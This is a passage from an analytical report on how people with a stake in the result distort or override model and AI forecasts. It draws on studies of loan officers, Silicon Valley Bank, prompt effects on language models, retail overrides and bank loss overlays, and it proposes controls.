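| Adviser | Average adjustment, adviser cannot take the blame | Average adjustment, adviser can take the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

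When managers could blame a human expert, they made smaller corrections, and their average forecast error was 18.40% rather than 16.98%. Being able to blame the AI did not have this effect. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expect their superiors to hold a person responsible more readily than a machine. When managers could blame the AI, those who were comfortable interacting with such systems made smaller corrections (4.48%) than those who were less comfortable (6.85%).

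The evidence is tentative. The difference between the human and the AI narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and only 23 managers had a human they could blame. The researchers also excluded 82 of the original 225 participants for failing comprehension questions, which left 87 managers whose adviser could not take the blame and 56 whose adviser could. If the groups started out equal in size, the exclusions removed more people from the second, which may have made the groups less comparable. The threat, having to write a justification of at least 200 characters, was also mild.

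An AI model might shield people from blame better in a finance department than it did here. Aschauer and colleagues note that a forecasting system may be easy to blame when superiors impose it on the whole company. If head office excuses every miss that followed the model, a reviewer has a reason to leave a forecast unchanged even when she knows it is poor. Her behaviour would look like automation bias, but she would be acting on her stake in avoiding blame.

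The list therefore also needs to record what happens to each reviewer if a forecast she changed is wrong, and what happens to her if a forecast she left alone is wrong.

### Overriding a good model to look skilled

A reviewer who always accepts the AI's forecasts may seem unnecessary. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) uses a formal model to show how worrying about this can lead a rational worker to override an algorithm that is better than she is.

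The worker predicts one of two equally likely outcomes, such as revenue reaching $104m or falling short. She is equally likely to be high-skill or low-skill, and only she knows which. Her own information is right with probability v_H if she is high-skill and v_L if she is low-skill. The algorithm is right with probability α, which is between v_L and v_H. Her manager sees the algorithm's prediction, her prediction and the outcome, then estimates the probability that she is high-skill. She wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

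Without an algorithm, both types of worker report honestly. The manager can judge a worker only by whether she was right, so the worker does best to report whatever she thinks most likely.

When an algorithm is available, the company would like high-skill workers to report their own views and low-skill workers to copy the algorithm. But then only high-skill workers would disagree with it, so the manager would take any override as proof of high skill, even if the override was wrong. With v_H at 0.62, the manager would put the chance that a worker who agreed with the algorithm was high-skill at only 38% if the prediction was right and 28% if it was wrong. Every low-skill worker would therefore want to override the algorithm, and the arrangement would fail.

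As more low-skill workers override, overriding becomes less impressive. The process settles when a low-skill worker who disagrees with the algorithm expects the same reputation whether she follows it or not. She then follows it with some probability γ, which is always below 1. The average accuracy of the workers' predictions is:

½ × [v_H + γα + (1 − γ)v_L]

In Weitzner's example, low-skill workers are right 55% of the time (v_L), the algorithm 60% (α) and high-skill workers 62% (v_H). When a low-skill worker and the algorithm disagree, the worker follows it only about 1.5% of the time (γ ≈ 0.015), although it is right in 55% of those cases. Review therefore lowers average accuracy from the algorithm's 60% to 58.5%, even though nobody has misunderstood anything. If everyone used the algorithm efficiently, average accuracy would be 61%.

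A more accurate algorithm reduces the problem because overriding it is more likely to end in an embarrassing error, and because high-skill workers disagree with it less often, which makes disagreement a weaker sign of skill. Hiding the algorithm's prediction from the manager would remove the signal, but Weitzner doubts that this is practical because the people who maintain the algorithm will want to see its predictions. A company also needs those predictions to calculate forecast value added.

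This is a theoretical model in which the worker knows exactly how good she is and makes only one prediction. Over many forecasts, a manager could judge her by her record. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews research suggesting that adjusting forecasts can convey competence and credibility, especially where companies do little to track accuracy afterwards. Concern for reputation can also discourage changes. Goodwin's examples, as SAS relates them, include forecasters who don't revise a number when new information arrives because they fear looking indecisive or incompetent.

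None of these reputational motives always pushes a forecast in the same direction. Weitzner's low-skill worker raises the forecast when her information points to a higher number than the algorithm's and lowers it when her information points to a lower one. A company should record such a stake as a reason to change the forecast or leave it alone, rather than as a wish for a high or low number.

### Usual stakes by role

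The table gives a starting point for five common roles. A company should check each entry against its own pay plans and rules.

| Role | Usual stake | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sales head | Stock, budget, quota | High if the forecast secures stock or budget, low if it sets a quota |
| Finance director issuing guidance | Meeting or beating what she told investors | Low for investors, often high inside the company |
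| Bank provisioning team | Reported profit, criticism from supervisors | Uncertain: low loss forecasts raise profit now, high ones build a cushion |
| Securities analyst | Access to the companies she covers, reputation for accuracy | Usually high, but perhaps low shortly before results |
| Auditor | Keeping the client, blame if the accounts prove wrong | Uncertain: towards management's number or towards caution |

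The first two rows have some support in the forecasting literature. The University of Cologne attributes inflated demand forecasts to sales staff wanting to avoid running out of stock. Supply Chain Management Review's *The cultural roots of forecasting failures* describes companies that keep one forecast for shareholders, which is often conservative, and another as their internal commitment, which is typically higher.

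A finance director may want a high public forecast when her company is raising money. IESE Insight, from the business school IESE, reports that a study by Armstrong, Dávila, Foster and Hand found that private venture-backed US companies strategically biased their financial forecasts both upward and downward.

The other three rows are based mainly on how these jobs work. A bank's managers may want low loss forecasts in a poor year, to protect profit, and high ones in a good year, to build a reserve. An overlay lets them move the forecast in either direction. An analyst who wants to please a company may publish a high forecast early in the year and a low one just before results, when the company's managers would like a number they can beat. An auditor who fears losing the client may accept whatever management prefers, so the company has to work out management's stake before it can fill in the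 auditor's row.

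## Protecting the forecast before it reaches the reviewer

Some of the people a company lists as having a stake in a forecast can shape it without overriding it. Suppose the analyst who runs the revenue model works for the division head. He could leave out a weak region, assume that more of the deals under negotiation will close, mention the hiring budget to a language model, or rerun the model until he gets a number he likes. The division head then receives a model forecast of $104m and only has to sign it.

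The analyst has changed M in the formula R = M + O. The override is zero, so the change doesn't appear in a record of overrides. Forecast value added is also zero, because it compares the reviewed forecast with the already distorted model forecast. If an honest reviewer removed the extra $4m, she would appear to have improved on the model when she had only undone the analyst's change.

### Loan officers who re-entered the data

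The most detailed field evidence comes from consumer lending and a conventional scoring model. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses records of 242,011 loan applications to a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer entered the customer's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) based only on *hard information*, such as income, debts and account history. If the rating was worse than a cut-off, the system rejected the application. The officer could not override the rejection but could change the details and request a new rating.

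Officers had good reason to try, because they could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their fixed salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether customers repaid. The average fee for a successful application was about 20 times the extra fee for a rating one notch better. Getting past the cut-off therefore mattered far more than any further improvement, much as $104m matters to the division head.

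The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application. One risk management system stored every attempt, 442,255 in all, but officers generally didn't know this and the bank's risk managers rarely used it.

In one example, a customer with recorded debts of €23,000 applied for a loan of €4,000. The rating was 12, one notch short of the cut-off. The officer first raised the customer's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, but the rating stayed at 12. The officer then changed the debts three times in two minutes. Cutting them to €10,000 gave a rating of 11, and raising them to €19,000 gave a 12 again. The officer then went back to €10,000, and the bank made the loan.

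On 1 January 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because it was concerned about the economy. It left the officers' targets unchanged.

| Rating at first attempt | Average attempts when the cut-off was 14 | Average attempts when the cut-off was 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The number of attempts jumped between ratings of 14 and 15 before the change, and between 11 and 12 after it. Officers made more attempts when a rating meant losing a loan, and the jump moved with the cut-off.

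Loans that took more attempts defaulted more often. That should not have happened if the extra attempts only corrected honest typing errors, although some may have done so. Under the old cut-off, among loans with a final rating of exactly 14, 12.15% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those with one or two. Under the new cut-off, the figures for loans rated 11 were 10.11% and 7.83%. For loans two notches better than the cut-off, the difference nearly disappeared in both periods. This makes it unlikely that the difference arose because customers with complicated finances needed more attempts and were also riskier, since that should have been true at other ratings too.

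Customers defaulted more often when officers made their attempts in quick succession and when officers reduced a customer's recorded debts or costs. Officers needed documents to prove extra income or assets, but they could just leave out a debt.

The loan officers appear to have gone further than the division head did in spring, when her correction was right. If the officers had made only accurate corrections, the loans they moved past the cut-off should have been no riskier than other loans with the same rating. The higher default rates suggest that many of the new entries were false, although the data cannot show how many officers knew they were false.

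About 16% of applications that failed at the first attempt had passed by the last. In the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. They also find that officers with low sales manipulated more towards the end of the year.

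### A changed assumption at Silicon Valley Bank

Assumptions can be easier to change than facts about a customer, because there may be no document to check them against. The Federal Reserve (2023) describes an example in its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

The bank used a conventional model to estimate how a change in interest rates would affect the value of its assets minus its liabilities. It held many long-term securities, which lose value when rates rise. In such a model, deposits offset part of that loss, and the offset grows the longer the bank assumes customers will leave their money at low rates.

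According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank had breached its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, it responded by lengthening the assumed duration of its deposits. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* calls this change "poorly supported". The bank had a consultant's study and its own analysis, but it lacked historical data and its deposits had grown recently. Rapidly rising rates also tend to shorten deposit duration.

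The model's risk estimate was now lower, although the bank had not reduced the risk itself. Rates kept rising, customers moved money into accounts that paid interest, and the bank breached the limit again. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describe a similar response to liquidity risk, the risk of running out of cash, in which the bank changed its assumptions after failing its own stress tests.

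Senior managers had a stake because their pay depended on short-term earnings and equity returns, and was not tied to risk measures. This does not prove that pay was the reason for the new assumption. The assumption alone did not cause the bank to fail, since the bank had also removed its protection against rising rates and lost more than $40bn of deposits in one day. But the case shows that a supporting study gives little protection if nobody independent tests it. The Federal Reserve found that the bank did not check the model's past predictions against results, and that its financial risk group collaborated with the business more than it challenged it.

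### Running the model until the answer is welcome

The analyst may be able to influence the forecast without changing any data or assumptions. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and some machine-learning models produce different forecasts each time someone retrains them. If he can run the model several times and keep one result, he can choose the forecast he prefers.

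Suppose that runs with the same inputs vary normally (in a bell curve) around $100m with a standard deviation of $3m, so about two-thirds fall between $97m and $103m. Suppose also that the runs are independent of one another, and that the analyst submits the highest and deletes the rest. On average, the highest of n runs is:

Highest of n runs = 100 + 3 × c(n)

Here c(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single run has a 9.1% chance of reaching $104m, so the chance that at least one of n runs reaches it is 1 − (1 − 0.091)ⁿ.

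| Number of runs | c(n) | Average of the highest run | Chance that at least one run reaches $104m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100.0m | 9% |
| 3 | 0.846 | $102.5m | 25% |
| 5 | 1.163 | $103.5m | 38% |
| 10 | 1.539 | $104.6m | 62% |
| 20 | 1.867 | $105.6m | 85% |

On average, the highest of ten runs is above the division head's threshold. If the analyst instead reruns the model until a forecast reaches $104m, he needs 11 runs on average, and the forecasts he submits average $105.4m. The model produced each of them from the correct data. He may not feel that he is cheating, because he can probably find something wrong with a run that came out at $97m.

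The result depends heavily on the standard deviation, and the value used here is only an illustration. If it were $1m, the best of ten runs would average $101.5m and would almost never reach $104m. The gain also shrinks if the runs tend to be high or low together, and disappears if the model gives the same answer every time. But an analyst with such a model could still try slightly different inputs, such as three years of sales history instead of five, and choose among the results.

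### What the wording of a prompt can do

A prompt can affect a forecast even when every figure in the prompt is correct. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) tested the effect of telling a language model what its output was for. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. The model scored each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1.

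The researchers used two prompts that were identical except that one included an extra sentence disclosing that the score would later help predict the company's stock return for the month. They compared the scores by calculating the monthly return from buying the top-scoring fifth of companies and selling the lowest-scoring fifth.

| Period | Monthly return, purpose disclosed | Monthly return, purpose not disclosed | Difference, percentage points |
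|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 1.552% | 1.069% | 0.483 |
| After the cutoff | 2.269% | 2.239% | 0.030 |

The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which a model has no training data, here 1 October 2023. For earlier months, the model could have learned patterns related to how companies' shares later performed. Cao and colleagues conclude that the extra sentence led the model to draw on those patterns rather than to read the transcripts better. In a separate test of forecast accuracy, scores from the prompt that disclosed the purpose did worse than the others after the cutoff. The advantage of disclosing the purpose also faded after the cutoff when the researchers used the model's scores for competitive pressure to predict earnings.

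This is a problem for a finance department that chooses its prompts by testing them on past quarters. A prompt that mentions the purpose of the forecast may improve forecasts of 2022 revenue but not of next quarter's. Quarters after the model's knowledge cutoff are a fairer test, although there may be few of them. Cao and colleagues had only 15 months of data after the cutoff, so they could have missed a small lasting benefit.

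Their extra sentence disclosed a purpose but no preference for a high or low score, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would lean towards $104m if the prompt mentioned the division head's hiring budget. In a later version of the paper, Cao and colleagues also say that instructions in the prompt could not fully correct the bias, and that unintentional hints in a conversation could cause it.

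A language model may also have a tilt that nobody put in the prompt. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 situations, such as whether a student would pass an exam. Each model estimated the probability of success and, in a separate question, the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%. The researchers measured the discrepancy, in percentage points, as:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

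If a model gives a project a 60% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure, its skew is +10. Fourteen models had positive skews of +4.2 to +16.6, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimism. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had skews of −5.1 and −7.7.

"Optimism" is a questionable name for this skew because the formula treats the probabilities of success and failure identically. A model that overstates whichever outcome it is asked about gets a positive score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini came close to doing this, with average estimates of about 57% for success and 56% for failure. A model that gave every even bet a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure would clearly be optimistic, but its skew would be zero.

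The results show that the answer depends on whether someone asks for the chance that an event will happen or the chance that it won't. GPT-5.4 had a skew of +10. With a skew of that size, asking for the chance that revenue will reach $104m would give a figure 10 points higher than asking for the chance that it will fall short and subtracting from 100. An analyst could ask both questions and report whichever answer he preferred.

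In Cho and Koshiyama's test, warning the model did not solve the problem. They told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, and its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. They describe this as removing about a third of the skew, but the skew is measured as a gap between paired answers, which is not quite the same as a change in the average estimate. They tested the warning on only one model.

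Small additions to the prompt had larger effects. In GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one favourable sentence, such as one mentioning a founder's ten years in the industry, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and one unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. Some movement is reasonable, because experience is relevant. But an analyst can raise a forecast using only true statements, for example by mentioning a strong sales team and leaving out an unhappy customer.

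The skew disappeared when the question gave the odds, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, because the models just repeated the figure. A revenue prompt could similarly include the share of past late-stage deals that closed. Someone would still have to choose which deals and years to count.

Cho and Koshiyama ran each question 5 to 10 times. In the two models they checked, changing the setting that controls randomness moved the average skew by no more than one point. This suggests that the average skew is stable, but it doesn't show how much individual answers vary. An analyst exploits that variation when he reruns a forecast. A company can measure it by running one forecast 30 times with identical inputs. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation of the 30 results will usually be within about a quarter of the true value.

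### Controls on inputs and runs

A company can start by having someone with no stake in the forecast save a copy of the data, assumptions, prompt, model version and settings before the model runs. The official forecast then uses only that copy. A rule like this would have stopped the loan officer from trying three different figures for the same debts.

Freezing does not help with anything that happened earlier. Sales staff can still withhold news of a cancellation, and loan officers allowed only one attempt might learn to adjust their first entry. Berg and colleagues found that loans from officers who had recently used the scoring system more had higher default rates, even after controlling for the number of attempts on each loan. They suggest that these officers had become better at manipulating the rating and needed fewer tries. Freezing also keeps out real news, so a contract signed after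 the freeze has to be added as an adjustment once the model has run, and such adjustments need their own rules.

When an assumption needs to change between forecasts, the company can run the old and new versions on the same data and report both results. At Silicon Valley Bank, this would have shown how much of the fall in reported risk came from the new deposit assumption and how much, if any, was real.

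The company should also decide in advance which run counts, for example the first one after 6pm on the third working day of the month. The analyst then can't pick the highest result, though the result still varies by chance. With a standard deviation of $3m, a single run has a 9% chance of reaching $104m and the same chance of being $96m or below. The analyst could also rehearse the day before and freeze whichever inputs gave the highest forecast, so it is safer to allow rehearsals only on data from earlier quarters.

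Averaging a set number of runs reduces the role of luck. Averaging n independent runs divides the standard deviation by √n, so with ten runs it falls from $3m to about $0.95m, and an average of $104m would be extremely unlikely. The number of runs has to be fixed beforehand, or the analyst can keep adding runs until the average looks good. He could also repeat the whole procedure and pick the best average, but the best of five would be only about $101.1m. Averaging does not remove an error that all the runs share, such as an order that appears twice in the data or a bias in the model.

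An automatic log of every run, including the discarded ones, shows repeated attempts. It should record the time, inputs, prompt and result, and neither the analyst nor the reviewer should be able to edit it. The European bank already had something close to this, but hardly anyone looked at it. The log can be used to check whether the analyst runs the model more often when the first result is just below $104m than when it is just above. If he does, that is a reason to ask questions but not proof of misconduct, since he may have been fixing a real mistake.

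A log misses anything done outside the system, such as testing a prompt on a private chatbot account. It is also unclear how much a log would deter people. The loan officers generally didn't know about theirs, so the study cannot show whether knowing would have changed their behavior.

Prompts should leave out the desired result. The division's prompt can specify the quantity, the period and the data without mentioning $104m, the hiring budget or the sales target. The analyst should use a new session for each forecast, because an earlier conversation may contain hints. Attached documents, such as a sales plan with the target in its title, can also contain hints. Leaving out the sales target may occasionally remove useful information, since sales staff work towards it. The evidence for this control is indirect, but the control takes little effort.

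An analyst can still include only the facts that help his case. A fixed template makes this harder if he has to fill in one line for new contracts and another for cancellations and lost customers every quarter.

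## Deciding when a reviewer may change the forecast

Head office could forbid the division head to change the forecast, which would stop her from biasing it. In the spring and summer example, that would have made the forecasts worse, because her only override was correct.

Allowing overrides can improve forecasts because reviewers know things the model doesn't, especially about new products and sudden shocks. But reviewers also change forecasts that were fine, sometimes because they have a stake in the outcome and sometimes for no good reason. Most of the field data come from stock planning and lending, where researchers can compare a model's recommendation with the person's decision.

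### Information, noise and lean

Overrides can harm forecasts by adding a *lean* or *noise*. A lean shifts forecasts in one direction on average, and a reviewer's stake in the outcome tends to cause one. Noise moves forecasts up and down for reasons unrelated to the eventual result.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, separate lean from noise in data from a spare-parts retail chain. Let b be the model's average signed error and o the average override, with M, O and A as before. Then:

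Change in average squared error = [(b + o)² − b²] + [var(O) + 2cov(M − A, O)]

The first bracket is the effect of the lean. In the second, var(O) is the variance of the overrides, which is pure noise if they contain no information. The covariance, cov, measures that information and is negative when the reviewer tends to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high.

The table applies this to four reviewers of the same model, which forecasts $4m too low half the time and $4m too high the other half. Its average squared error before review is 16.

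| Reviewer | Override when model is too low / too high | Effect of lean | Noise minus information | Average squared error after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches both errors | +4 / −4 | 0 | −16 | 0 |
| Division head | +4 / 0 | +4 | −12 | 8 |
| Always adds $4m | +4 / +4 | +16 | 0 | 32 |
| Adds or subtracts $4m on a coin toss | ±4 / ±4 | 0 | +16 | 32 |

The last two reviewers do equal damage. Head office could correct for the one who always adds $4m by subtracting $4m, until she noticed and started adding $8m. No fixed correction would help with the coin tosses. Forecast value added would be zero for both reviewers, because it uses absolute errors and so gives less weight to large misses.

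A reviewer can also have private information and still make the forecast worse. If the model is $2m too low and she adds $5m for a contract worth $2m, she is right to raise the forecast but leaves it $3m too high. When the average override is close to zero, overrides reduce squared error only if results differ from the model's forecast, on average, by more than half the override, in the same direction. At the spare-parts chain, they differed by about 87% of the override. The merchants' average override was tiny, so nearly all of the improvement came from their information rather than from correcting a consistent bias in the model.

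### Merchants and car parts

Human intervention had opposite effects on profit in two field experiments in spare-parts retailing. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), merchants who could override a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. In the later experiment, human adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation, according to the abstract of *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*.

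Merchants overrode the tool's decisions in the first experiment, whereas in the second they changed the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, which still calculated the stock. This difference may explain the reversal, but the experiments may also have differed in other ways, so the explanation is only plausible.

In both experiments, human changes helped with new products. In the first, merchants increased profit on products in their growth stage but lost money on mature and declining ones. In the second, overrides cut the average squared error for growth products from 5.98 to 2.35, on a scale that adjusts for the number of stores. The error for established products hardly changed, from 2.26 to 2.25. Only 521 of the 17,476 products were in the growth stage.

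Among all products, merchants' overrides reduced forecast error only for those with high profit margins. The fifth of products with the highest margins accounted for 97% of the net profit gain from overrides, while overrides slightly reduced profit in three of the lower-margin tenths of products. Yet among established products, merchants overrode about four-fifths of the forecasts whether the margin was high or low. A company could probably keep most of the benefit while letting merchants change far fewer forecasts.

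Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole studied a model that recommends which of nearly half a million car parts a retailer should stock in each store. They summarise the results in FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. In the product category they examined, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. In 53% of cases the managers made the right decision, in about 10% they missed a chance to improve on the model, and in 38% they overrode it when they probably shouldn't have.

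These percentages imply that only about 10 of every 48 overrides were right. Managers' overrides improved stocking decisions for new products and for parts with volatile demand, but managers were only slightly more likely to intervene in those cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one, so if managers overrode 48% of recommendations for the older part, they would override about 50% for the new one.

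The same study shows a stake affecting overrides. Some stores belonged to the retailer and others to independent owners, who tended to be careful with cash and saw the model as a ploy to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both, but 37% of the overrides for independent stores were downward, compared with 7% for company stores. The extra downward overrides made decisions worse, because managers often left out parts that would probably have sold.

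A count of overrides would have missed this, since only the direction changed. Knowledge of local demand is a weak defence of the independent owners' preferences, because it should have improved the decisions. A better defence is that the owner pays for the stock. A part that sells after eleven months may suit the retailer more than the owner, so some of the disagreement may have been about whose money was at risk. Choi and colleagues suggest selling on consignment, where the owner pays for a part only after selling it. This would remove much of the owner's reason to resist.

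The managers' own position may have contributed. According to an earlier conference abstract, *(When) Does Human Intervention in Predictive Analytics Judgments Help Or Hurt?*, analysts accountable for specific outcomes tended to go along with the views of the people evaluating them.

The pattern extends beyond car parts. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. As in earlier research, upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse. Downward adjustments typically helped, particularly when they were large. The study found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

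A reviewer's stake could produce this difference between upward and downward changes. Sales staff who fear running out of stock welcome a high forecast, so they may need strong evidence to lower one and very little to raise one. Honest optimism would have the same effect. Either way, a company has some reason to ask for better evidence when reviewers override a forecast in the direction they would like. More general advice to intervene less already exists. *Against Your Better Judgment?* surveyed 149 forecasters and concluded that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited such adjustments.

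### Larger adjustments when the forecaster is an AI

Planners may treat an AI forecast differently from an ordinary statistical one. For *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system.

In their journal abstract, McKinley, Brau and Aloysius report that the type of algorithm made no significant difference by itself in the laboratory, but planners in the field made larger adjustments to AI forecasts. In both settings, people changed the forecasts more when the algorithm performed badly, and this reaction was stronger if the algorithm was an AI. The researchers think people expect more from AI and so are more disappointed when it fails.

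The laboratory study isolates the effect of the AI label better because the retailer changed the system as well as its name. The retailer's planners may have made larger adjustments partly because the new system was unfamiliar. Their adjustments don't appear to reflect a stake in the outcome, since they lowered forecasts that were too high, raised those that were too low, and made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved.

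When deciding how much discretion to allow reviewers, a company that replaces an old model with an AI should expect larger overrides at first, and shouldn't take them as evidence that its planners know more than they used to. A recent forecasting error also gives a reviewer with a stake in the outcome a respectable reason to reject the next unwelcome forecast. Aloysius advises planners to change a forecast only when they know about a special event that the system doesn't, such as a supplier strike, bad weather or a competitor's supply problems.

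### Credit decisions and the loan officer's Friday

A reviewer's knowledge and motives are easier to see in lending. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 companies that supply other businesses on credit. A neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. Half of the suppliers received a slider that let them adjust the recommendation to reflect their expertise and private information.

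Suppliers with the slider ended up with customers who paid better and had better credit scores. The improvement came only from very opaque private firms, which had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For private firms that used social media, the slider made no detectable difference to credit risk. An override was therefore not justified just because a customer was small and private, since the model could use data that a traditional lender would not have had. Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the scoring platform, though the results are not entirely favorable to its model.

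Where suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on more credit risk and won more future orders. Costello and colleagues could not observe the lenders' incentives, so the extra risk could reflect pressure to sell or a sensible exchange of risk for revenue. A company can leave the risk forecast unchanged and record the decision to accept more risk separately, so that the forecast still reflects the estimated risk even if the decision turns out badly.

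The difficulty of a case is not enough reason to give a person the final say. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, describes a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. Some borrowers are hard to judge because data are missing, which a person may be able to supply, but a complex loan may come with plenty of data that a person struggles to combine.

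The algorithm's advantage was also larger at approval thresholds where the underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. That fits how the European bank's loan officers behaved near their rating cut-off.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, try to measure information, stakes and mental limits side by side at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the profit on the officer's terms with the profit they calculated for the AI's terms.

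On average, officers reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The median effect was almost zero, and officers improved on the AI in 52% of cases.

| Influence on the loan officer | Examples of how the researchers measured it | Effect on profit added by the officer, % of its standard deviation | Share of explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft information | Comments on suppliers, family support or lawsuits | +3.2 to +12.7 | 10% |
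| Stakes | Personal connections, lagging behind colleagues, late on Friday with weekly targets due | −9.3 to −15.5 | 14% |
| Mental limits: complexity | Unfamiliar industry, borrower has other loans | −10.0 to −20.5 | 38% together with fatigue |
| Mental limits: fatigue | Busy hours, the half hour before dinner | −3.6 to −5.5 | 38% together with complexity |

Mental limits explained more of the variation than having a stake in the outcome did. If the same is true of revenue forecasts, a company that deals only with conflicts of interest will leave much of the harm in place.

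The categories can overlap. An officer working late on a Friday may be chasing a target or may just be tired, and one who knows the borrower may be better informed as well as more lenient. The sample also leaves out loans that officers rejected, so officers get no credit for avoiding bad loans. But a change in July 2024 supports the distinction. When the company began explicitly considering defaults in officers' evaluations, the harm associated with most measures of stakes fell, while the harm associated with complexity and fatigue rose. These opposite shifts would be surprising if all the measures captured the same thing.

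### Warranty provisions: a lean without much of a stake

If a reviewer's estimates tend to be too high or too low, that does not prove a stake is the cause. *Warranty Provisions* (Becker and Schölzel, 2025) compared machine-learning and human estimates of the money a large European manufacturer should set aside for warranty claims. The models were more accurate than the company's experts on individual obligations. Their advantage was larger for the totals across similar products, because they overstated costs less often and by less than the experts did.

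The experts' overstatements distorted the accounts more than the individual errors would suggest, because errors in the same direction accumulate in a total, while random errors tend to cancel out. Becker and Schölzel attribute the larger human errors mainly to two faults in the company's method, which anchored estimates to historical cost and applied broad averages to products that differed, although the experts might have been building a reserve for a bad year. In interviews, Becker and Schölzel also heard about strategic considerations and auditors who preferred to keep the process unchanged. Both help explain why the company kept using a poor method.

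The study compares human estimates with machine estimates, but the people in it did not review a machine's figures. It still suggests that a company should examine the method behind its overrides before blaming the person who made them. Removing the experts' stake would not have corrected their reliance on historical cost.

### Overlays on expected credit losses

Bank overlays are the hardest case because the argument for human judgement is strongest where that judgement is hardest to check. Under IFRS 9, the international accounting standard for loans, banks make provisions for losses they expect but have not yet suffered. Their models are based on past defaults, which provide little evidence about the effects of a new kind of trade war or a sudden loss of energy supplies.

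The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, accepts this argument. Its *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) covers 51 banks and describes overlays as the best solution for new risks when data are insufficient. It ranks forcing those risks into a statistical model second and ignoring them last. At the end of 2023, overlays made up roughly a quarter of the provisions on performing loans (those that borrowers were still repaying), and their share showed no sign of falling.

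The same review found that banks with higher profits before provisions had larger overlays relative to their loans. This relationship was statistically significant, while the models' provisions showed no such relationship. The ECB concludes that overlays are also a potential tool for *earnings management*, the practice of choosing accounting estimates to reach a desired profit.

Suppose a bank wants to report a steady profit of €100m. Its model's estimate of expected losses stays at €60m, and the bank starts with an overlay of €20m, a quarter of its €80m total provisions. Any change in provisions moves profit by the same amount in the opposite direction, ignoring tax and loan write-offs.

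| €m | Profit before provisions | Model's estimate | Overlay at year end | Change in overlay | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong year | 130 | 60 | 50 | +30 | 100 |
| Weak year | 80 | 60 | 30 | −20 | 100 |

With a constant overlay, the bank would have reported €130m and then €80m. Its managers can defend both changes by pointing to geopolitical risk in the strong year and saying in the weak year that the risk has receded. The model can't be used to test either claim, because the overlay was added for a risk on which the model has no relevant data. Losses may take years to appear, and if they never do, that doesn't prove the provision was unreasonable.

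The ECB's evidence for this mechanism is indirect. It compared different banks at a single date rather than following each bank through good and bad years. The model's provisions didn't rise with profit, although they should have if more profitable banks needed larger provisions because they charged higher interest to riskier customers. The remaining innocent explanation is that these banks were more exposed to risks their models couldn't capture.

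Overlays also had problems that earnings management would not explain. About a third of the banks lacked a sound process for handling information and relied too heavily on subjective judgement. Many added to total provisions for a risk but ignored it when deciding which loans had become riskier. IFRS 9 requires a bank to provide for lifetime losses on those loans instead of only the next year's, so this inconsistency kept provisions down. Banks with such practices had lower provisions on average, and the ECB remarks that banks have natural incentives not to improve these practices.

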